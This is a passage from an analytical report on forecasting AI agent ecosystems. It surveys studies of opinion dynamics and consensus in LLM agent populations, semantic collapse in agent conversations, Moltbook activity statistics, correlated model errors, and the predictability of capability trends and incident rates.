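P = ½[1 + tanh(Jk + h)],

where J measures conformity. In all three models h was much larger than J. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest sampling temperature, J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8. According to the formula, an agent whose four neighbours all answer "no" still answers "yes" 94 per cent of the time. Phi-4-mini hardly responded to its neighbours at all.

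De Nobili also swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" for entire runs. The Llama and Phi-4-mini grids then aligned in the opposite direction, which confirms that the preferred word had determined the outcome. Agreement in such a group is no better as evidence than the answer from asking the same model the same question many times.

These results show that bias can overwhelm conformity, but not how often it does. The models were small, the prompt was minimal, and the labels were the pair that De Marzo and colleagues had found especially biased. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt could greatly change the balance between J and h.

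### Why larger populations can be more predictable

Agents in a large population rarely see everyone else's opinion. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that met only in random pairs. At each meeting, both agents chose one of two words. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The whole population nearly always came to agree on one word, although the rules rewarded only matches within pairs.

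An agent with a five-meeting memory has only 1,365 possible memory states. The team obtained each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, stored the results, and used them to simulate populations far too large for direct runs. The method's results agreed closely with those of direct runs. The team tested four models on eleven pairs of words that earlier work had found sensitive to bias, and all the agents in a population used the same model.

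Larger populations settled on the same one of the two words more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63 per cent of runs settled on "African" in the smallest of four populations, and 72, 98 and 100 per cent did so in the successively larger ones, although a single agent with an empty memory had no preference. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

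A *mean-field* calculation explains the certainty. It replaces individual agents with the shares of the population in each memory state, which is exact when the population is infinitely large. If x_k is the share in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The equation has no random term. Every run starts with empty memories, so every infinitely large population follows the same course to the same result. In some cases only one consensus is stable. In others both are, but the common starting point leads to one of them.

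Finite populations depart from this course by chance. If N agents with no preference each choose between two words, the share choosing either word has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. This is 10 percentage points for 24 agents, which may be enough to send the population to the other consensus, but only half a point for 10,000. A larger population reduces this noise without making each agent's task harder here, because an agent remembers five meetings regardless of population size. In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, a larger group also gave each agent a longer list to read.

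The winning word can be predicted from the whole system of choices, but not always from a single agent's initial preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had almost identical initial preferences, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Large Llama populations did not reach consensus on either word in the pairs "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

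### A fitted model of 10,000 communities

Agents in practical systems also exchange reasons, differ in expertise and communicate only with certain others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 communities with these features. In most of them, 32 agents spent eight rounds considering a question with two possible answers. The questions were 40 mathematics problems and 20 political statements. Each agent had its own area of expertise or personal profile, and friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. In every round, each agent read the latest messages from the agents it had ties to, grouped by whether the tie was friendly or unfriendly, and sent its own answer with one supporting reason.

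The team fitted a version of the Ising model, in which each atom of a magnet responds to the atoms it is connected to rather than to the average of all of them. With an agent's opinion written as s = +1 or −1, the rule is equivalent to

P(sᵢ = +1) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = a × (sum of friends' opinions) + b × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions) + gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, which El and colleagues estimated from its profile and the question. They fitted the constants to changes from one round to the next, then tested the rule on new questions.

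The weight a ranged from about 1 to 3, and b from about −0.5 to 0.7. A negative b means that agents move away from the opinions of unfriendly contacts. This happened clearly in only one of the eight combinations of model and question type. In most of the others, agents moved slightly towards the opinions of even unfriendly contacts. Because agents were rarely pushed away from opposing opinions, communities tended towards consensus. El and colleagues also varied the randomness in the fitted rule and found that all eight combinations were on the ordered side of the transition, which corresponds to β above 1 in the majority rule.

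#### Accuracy for single communities

Agents seldom change their opinions, so persistence, the rule that repeats each agent's last opinion, is usually right. El and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to agents that switch and agents that stay, and to both answers. On this measure, persistence scores exactly 50 per cent one round ahead. A stronger baseline is the mean-field rule, which uses each agent's own leaning and the average opinion of the whole community, but not the ties between agents. The table gives results for random networks that the team had not used for fitting.

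| Model and questions | One round ahead: fitted rule | One round ahead: mean-field | Whole run: fitted rule | Whole run: mean-field | Whole run: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 86.3% | 59.2% | 77.2% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3n, political | 75.1% | 67.9% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5, political | 78.8% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1, political | 80.8% | 53.6% | 69.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
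| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 80.8% | 72.7% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5, mathematics | 85.2% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 76.4% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 56.8% |

The fitted rule beats the mean-field rule by 7 to 27 percentage points when predicting one round ahead. Much of this advantage disappears when it predicts a whole run from only the starting opinions. It still has the highest score in every row, but on mathematics its lead is only 0.1 points for Gemma and 0.3 points for Llama. In those two cases, knowing who is connected to whom adds almost nothing to a forecast based on the average opinion. A rule that left out interaction scored between 45 and 60 per cent.

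The result does not seem to depend on the models in the table being small or old. In communities of 64 agents, half of them running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fitted rule reached 80 to 82 per cent one round ahead and 67 to 70 per cent over whole runs.

#### Shares of outcomes

The rule is better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurs. El and colleagues sorted the communities into five groups by outcome. A community that began with a clear majority could keep it, lose it or switch to the other side, and one that began without a majority could form one or stay split. The team then used the fitted rule to simulate the communities from their real starting opinions, drawing each new opinion at random with the predicted probability. The simulated shares of the five outcomes differed from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for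 political statements. The largest error was about 10 points.

The team ran each combination of agents, question and network four times, changing only the random draws in the models' text, and the four runs still often fell into different groups. This internal variability limits how well any rule could predict a single community.

The opening opinions explain some of the agreement in the shares. They largely determine how many communities begin with a clear majority, and therefore which outcomes each community can reach. The rule also gets the shares right despite describing individual agents incorrectly. Its simulated communities contain too many agents that change sides more than twice, but this error largely cancels out in the group totals.

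Some changes had a consistent direction. On mathematics, more communities moved from a wrong majority to a correct one than the reverse, for all four models. In the fit, friends who held the correct answer had more influence than friends who held the wrong one. On political statements, communities based on three of the four models drifted to the right. As with word choice, agents that share a model can change in the same direction even when the outcome of a particular run is uncertain.

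### Semantic collapse

In conversations without a fixed question, where there is no majority to measure, researchers can track how far the subject matter moves. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. They ran three conversations with each of five models. Every ten rounds they converted the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated.

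The agents kept adding new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. Kong and colleagues call this combination *semantic collapse*. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. Discussions among people on Reddit, matched by topic and length, moved an average of 0.14 further from their starting points.

This distance can plateau without the conversation narrowing, just as differences in the Lorenz model level off while the model keeps moving. The low level of the plateau compared with human discussions is better evidence of a limited range. Kong and colleagues also measured the variety of meanings within equal amounts of text. It fell between the early and late parts of the runs, but only by 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.038).

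The range stayed low under 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, larger groups, mixtures of models and random disturbances every 30 rounds. Raising Phi-4's sampling temperature from 0 to 2 made its vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the model's average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more varied output increased the distances between runs, mainly because each run degenerated into different nonsense. Most conditions had three runs, so the experiments could have missed modest improvements, but no intervention came close to reliably widening the range.

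The same pattern appeared when a single model kept responding to its own output, so it doesn't require interaction between agents. Kong and colleagues suggest that this happens because phrases already common in the context become more likely to recur. In Llama 3 8B, parts of the network that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences grew more active during the conversation, while words that were rare at the start tended to disappear. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it for the other models.

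It is harder to predict where a particular conversation will level off. Kong and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the first 50 rounds and used it to estimate the later plateau, with an average error of 0.06. But the late distances varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.056. If they were normally distributed, always guessing their average would give an average error of about 0.045. The early rounds therefore appear to add little to a forecast based on the average across runs, which is the equivalent of a climatological forecast of the weather.

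### Moltbook

Field data became available in January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network where AI agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents between 27 January and 6 October.

It is not clear how many of these agents acted on their own. People create the agents and write their instructions. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts then registered, an average of 88 each. It also found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. The data therefore reflect the behavior of language models, the instructions people gave them, and possibly ordinary scripts or people posting through agents' accounts.

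The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, only a few dozen agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. A forecast that extended the growth of the first weeks would have greatly overestimated later activity.

Attention to individual posts was much more regular. If N(t) is the number of comments a post has received by age t, its growth over the last half hour is

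γ(t) = average of N(t)/N(t − 30 minutes) − 1.

Across all posts studied, γ fell roughly as t^(−1.23), which De Marzo and colleagues consider close to the 1/t decay that others had found on Twitter. As a post ages from one hour to ten, its percentage growth would fall 17-fold with this exponent, compared with tenfold under an exact 1/t law. The difference is larger over long periods. If every post followed the average, the number of comments on a post would increase without limit under an exact 1/t law but level off with an exponent of 1.23.

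To test whether the pattern lasted, the study compared posts from the 15th of each month from February to August, following each for 30 days. Attention decayed in a similar way in all seven cohorts. The time from a post's creation to its last comment also had nearly the same distribution in each cohort. Most posts received their last comment within hours, while a few stayed active for days. The active population shrank by more than 90% over this period, so the decay did not depend much on the number of agents.

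The comparison covers only posts with fewer than 100 comments, which make up 99.5 per cent of posts but contain about 38 per cent of comments. Each cohort represents a single day. Moltbook's design may also contribute to the regularity, since its feed can rank posts by score and so affects which ones agents see.

Other patterns differed from those on human networks or changed over time. On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they rise as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes. The exponent stayed below 1 regardless of the post's age or its author's standing. During the launch, the distribution of comments per post fitted a power law, in which the frequency of very large discussions falls as a fixed power of their size. Over the whole period, a distribution with fewer extremely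 large discussions fitted better.

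## Which aggregate properties of an AI ecosystem can be forecast

An AI ecosystem may have something like a climate, which forecasters can predict even though they cannot predict its weather. The regularities in agent populations support this conclusion only under premises that hold for the atmosphere but may fail for AI. A more basic worry, unrelated to chaos, is that for some systems no method of prediction may be faster than letting the system run.

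### Computational irreducibility and coarse variables

The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes *computationally irreducible*. To find the state of an irreducible process after a million steps, a forecaster has to work through the million steps or do an equally long computation, even with perfect knowledge of the starting state. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to understand.

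Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this matters only to someone who wants the exact outcome. They looked for predictable coarse variables in elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

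Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, using a function P. They then searched for a rule B for the coarse cells that satisfies

P(A^(Nt) a) = B^t P(a)

for every starting row a, where A is the original rule. Running the original for Nt steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and running B for t steps.

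Rule 146 is one of their examples. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its two neighbours form the pattern 001, 100 or 111. The resulting sequence of rows looks random. But suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and each block is represented by a coarse cell that is 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. Viewed every three steps, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. This is because, under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is all 1s after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start.

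They found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 automata. They did not know whether more computing power would have let them find one for the other 16.

#### What the result leaves open

A coarse variable can be predictable but uninteresting. If rule 146 starts from a random row, only one block in 512 consists entirely of 1s after three steps, and only one in about 33,000 after six. The coarse forecast is exact, but it soon amounts to little more than "no long runs of 1s". Israeli and Goldenfeld's example from rule 110, the only elementary rule they knew to be proven irreducible, is weaker still, and they call it trivial themselves. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a coarse variable that marks this sequence is zero from the first step onward.

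Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, contains more useful examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the next cell is empty. Grouping its cells in pairs gives three coarse states, roughly empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Rule 184 is not one of the complex rules, but the paper also coarse-grains an automaton that can carry out any computation, and the coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure in it.

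Finding such variables takes trial and error. Even blocks of four cells can be labelled 0 or 1 in 65,534 ways. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse rule at a large enough scale, because the rule for a large block contains no more information than the rule for a single cell. Their numerical tests support this, but they have not proved it. They left probabilistic systems to later work, and these include most AI agents, which sample their tokens at random.

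*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) adds that the emergent properties and long-term behaviour of many automata cannot be computed from the microscopic rule. This is compatible with the coarse-graining results, since one system can have both predictable and unpredictable coarse variables. But it counts against the broader view in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) that asking only for approximate answers removes the obstacle to prediction for every natural and social science with an empirical foundation. The automata show that irreducibility does not rule out forecasts of coarse variables, but whether a given variable of an AI ecosystem is predictable remains an empirical question.

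A forecaster must also know which variables will matter. In 2020, nobody had reason to forecast how many upvotes AI agents would give one another. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, separates this problem from ordinary prediction. He constructs an infinite system in which every possible variable is on a known list, yet no algorithm can decide for each one whether it will ever become relevant. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which requires deciding whether any given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. In a finite deterministic system, an exhaustive search could determine which variables become relevant. An AI ecosystem runs on finite hardware, so the impossibility result does not apply to it, but Palessandro notes that such a search can be infeasible in practice.

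### The argument from climate in four premises

Since theory leaves the question open, the case for forecasting an AI ecosystem has to rest on conditions like those for the climate:

1. The quantity has a distribution that changes slowly compared with the time it takes to estimate it.
2. The forecast concerns an average or share over many nearly independent units.
3. The forecaster knows the conditions that drive the distribution, or states which conditions the forecast assumes.
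4. Someone has tested the forecasting model on cases outside the data used to fit it.

#### New models change the rules

More carbon dioxide changes the forcing on the climate but not the laws of physics, whereas a new language model changes how every agent that uses it responds. When Flint and colleagues kept the game and the words the same and changed only the model, the agents agreed on "his" instead of "her". Energy balance constrains the global mean temperature whatever the weather does, but AI ecosystems have no known equivalent constraint. Computing power limits how much text agents can produce in a day but not what they write, and companies keep adding more computing power.

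Some regularities hold across models. The voting rule that El and colleagues fitted had the same form for all four of their models, but the weight of a friend's opinion differed threefold, so a forecaster would have to measure the constants again for each new model. This is feasible in a laboratory, since estimating a share of about 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, at two standard errors, takes roughly 340 independent runs.

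An AI ecosystem outside the laboratory runs only once, and its mix of models changes during data collection. The first premise can therefore hold only for quantities that depend little on which models are in use. The decay of attention on Moltbook may be one. It stayed the same between February and August 2026, although owners probably moved many agents to newer models in that period. The study did not test the effect of changing models.

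#### Agents that err together

Suppose that N units each have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first part shrinks toward zero as N grows, but the second does not. With ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average never falls below 0.2σ², which is the variance of an average of five independent units.

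| Number of units | Variance for ρ = 0 | For ρ = 0.2 | For ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.47σ² | 0.85σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.79σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.77σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.0001σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.77σ² |

The last column uses a measured value. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At this correlation, averaging three models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

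The figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither forecast is flawed.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each has a correct answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

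Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. The share would have been 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and independent, and 75 per cent if all firms had used the same ranking. Some of the agreement between models is justified, because some applicants suit the job better than others.

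An ecosystem may not have a single ρ. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement a researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. If some questions are simply hard, many models will get the same ones wrong.

The correlation also harms a forecast less than the formula suggests if the shared part stays constant. Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a forecaster who knows this can subtract it. In the populations that Flint and colleagues studied, a shared tendency even made the result of a large group more certain. The term ρσ² limits a forecast when the shared part varies unpredictably, for example when a provider updates the model behind thousands of agents, which then count as one draw. Correlations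 measured across questions do not show how much the shared part varies from month to month.

#### Heavy tails

Averaging over many units may reduce error only slowly if a few units are enormous, even when the units are independent. For Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, De Marzo and colleagues fitted a power law in which the density of posts with x comments falls as x^(−2.22). A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. With an exponent of 2.22, the typical error of an average over N posts shrinks only as N^(−0.18), instead of the usual N^(−0.5), so halving the error takes about 47 times as many posts rather than four.

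A pure power law makes the average number of comments per post look harder to forecast than it is, because the distribution that fits the whole period better has a finite variance. But a single post can still change a day's average a lot. The largest thread had 113,707 comments, which would add 11 to the average on a day with 10,000 new posts, while the average over the whole period was below 5. The average also depends heavily on whether spam is counted, because the 0.8 per cent of posts that bots had flooded held about half of all the comments the team had stored.

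Forecasters can often avoid the problem by choosing a different statistic. The share of posts that still receive comments after a day has a standard error of at most 0.5/√N if posts are independent, however large the largest thread is. The mean lifetime of a post is a worse choice because it depends on how long posts are followed. Lifetimes on Moltbook have a density that falls roughly as t^(−1.35) over the 30 days that the study followed each post. If the same law continued, following posts for 60 days would raise the mean by about half.

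#### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike rain, people and AI agents can read a forecast about themselves and act on it. The published forecast then becomes one of the conditions in the third premise.

Let g(f) be the outcome when the published forecast is f. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies using agents would have a security incident next year if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in the forecast leads companies to prevent half a point:

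g(f) = 10 − 0.5f.

A forecast of 10 per cent then leads to an outcome of 5 per cent and looks badly wrong. A forecast of 6.7 per cent comes true, because g(6.7) ≈ 6.7, where g(f) is the outcome that follows a forecast of f. If g is continuous and stays between 0 and 100 per cent, at least one self-consistent forecast exists, because g(f) − f cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 100.

This reply has two weaknesses. The forecaster has to know how strongly people will react to the forecast, and there may be more than one self-consistent forecast. If agents adopt whichever of two technical standards they expect to win, forecasting that either one will win can cause it to win. The forecaster can still predict what would happen if nobody acted on the forecast, but later events may never test that prediction.

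There is little evidence on how strong such reactions are. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether human forecasts moved towards those of language models. They did, but mostly because they moved towards the true answer. The remaining effect was 0.023 (95 per cent interval −0.027 to 0.073), where 1 would mean that people fully adopted the models' forecasts. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also measured only the influence of AI on human forecasts, which is one step in a feedback from forecasts to events.

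#### Tests outside the fitting data

El and colleagues tested whether their rule for GPT-4o-mini might describe only the conversations it was fitted to. They applied it to types of network that they had not used for fitting, including square and triangular grids. It predicted opinions one round ahead with a balanced accuracy of 85 to 98 per cent, and opinions over whole runs with 60 to 89 per cent. It was the most accurate of the five methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the other, a simpler version of the rule scored 0.3 points higher.

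These tests used different questions and networks, but agents always answered a single yes-or-no question, their ties never changed, and they remembered only the latest messages. The rule also ignores what the messages contain. Its form carries over to other models, but the team fitted new constants for each one, so the tests don't show that a forecaster could predict a model's behaviour before testing it.

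### Four candidates

The table applies the four premises to four kinds of forecast, listed from best to least supported. The order is a judgement based on the evidence in this report, not a published ranking.

| Property | Slowly changing distribution | Nearly independent units | Known conditions | Tested outside the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shares over repeated runs | Yes, for a fixed model | Yes | Yes, researchers set them | Yes |
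| Shape of attention decay on a platform | Yes, for seven months | Partly, posts compete in one feed | Partly | Partly, on later posts |
| Capability trends | No, the slope has changed | No, there is one history | Rarely stated | Partly, for about a year |
| Rates of serious incidents | Unknown | Doubtful, agents share models | Partly | Inference only |

#### Outcome shares and attention

Outcome shares are the strongest candidate for forecasting because researchers can repeat the experiment as often as they like, and because El and colleagues' fitted rule closely reproduced the shares on new questions. The same method might work for agents in use outside the laboratory, where tasks are open-ended and the agents choose whom to contact, but this is an inference.

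The evidence on attention comes from a real platform, but De Marzo and colleagues compared the monthly groups of posts afterwards, rather than making a forecast in February and checking it in August. Such a forecast would probably have succeeded for the decay of attention. It would have failed for some other patterns, such as the depth of discussions (the longest chain of replies), because the distribution of depths had one peak during the launch and two over the longer period.

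Over the whole period, discussions with more comments were much wider but hardly deeper. Depth increased as the number of comments to the power 0.1, and width, the largest number of comments at any one level, increased as the power 1.1. A discussion with ten times as many comments was therefore only about 1.3 times as deep but nearly 13 times as wide. This pattern may come from the agents' habits or from the way Moltbook shows them posts. If Moltbook's design matters, a change to the feed could quickly alter the pattern, so a forecast should state that it assumes the present design.

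#### Capability trends

Forecasts of AI progress often extend a past trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Epoch reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

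A curve can change slope without any visible break. For example, a quantity might have two parts, one that doubles every seven months and another that starts at 1 per cent of the first part's size but doubles every three months. After a year, the total is 5 per cent above the seven-month trend, which is easy to mistake for noise. After four years, it is nearly seven times the trend.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. It also estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. After another year of growth, that would become about 19 hours at the slower rate and 92 hours at the faster one.

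The measure has a limited range. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Both forecasts are above 16 hours, so METR would need longer tasks to tell which was closer.

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove progress, such as computing power and research effort, will keep changing as it did before. This is neither of Lorenz's kinds of prediction, because a fitted line does not model how the present state evolves or how the system responds to a stated condition. It resembles a persistence forecast, except that the rate of change persists instead of the value. Persistence can work well over short periods. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra the index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the rate Epoch had already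 reported.

A trend could become a prediction of the second kind if researchers established how capability responds to computing power and stated how much computing power they assume. Averaging would still help less than it does for the climate. The index averages over many tests, which reduces measurement noise, but its frontier is the score of the single best model. There is also only one history of AI development, so researchers have no ensemble from which to estimate how differently it might have gone.

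#### Incident rates

The argument that we can forecast how often AI systems cause harm is almost entirely inference. If incidents are independent, a count of n has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, so a hundred incidents give the rate to within about 10 per cent. But agents that share a model can fail for the same reason. If incidents come in clusters of ten, a hundred of them contain only as much information as ten independent ones, and the error is about 32 per cent.

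The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. If the real number halves while the share people detect rises from 20 to 60 per cent, reports increase by 50 per cent. Forecasters therefore have to specify what counts as an incident, how many agents were running and how observers find incidents.

Failure rates on a fixed set of tests are easier to forecast because they are shares of outcomes over repeated runs. In the software repair experiments by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, the share of solved tasks varied by only a few percentage points between repetitions. Rare failures are still hard to estimate. If a model completes 3,000 independent test runs without a serious failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. At that limit, a service with a million runs a day would have a thousand serious failures daily.
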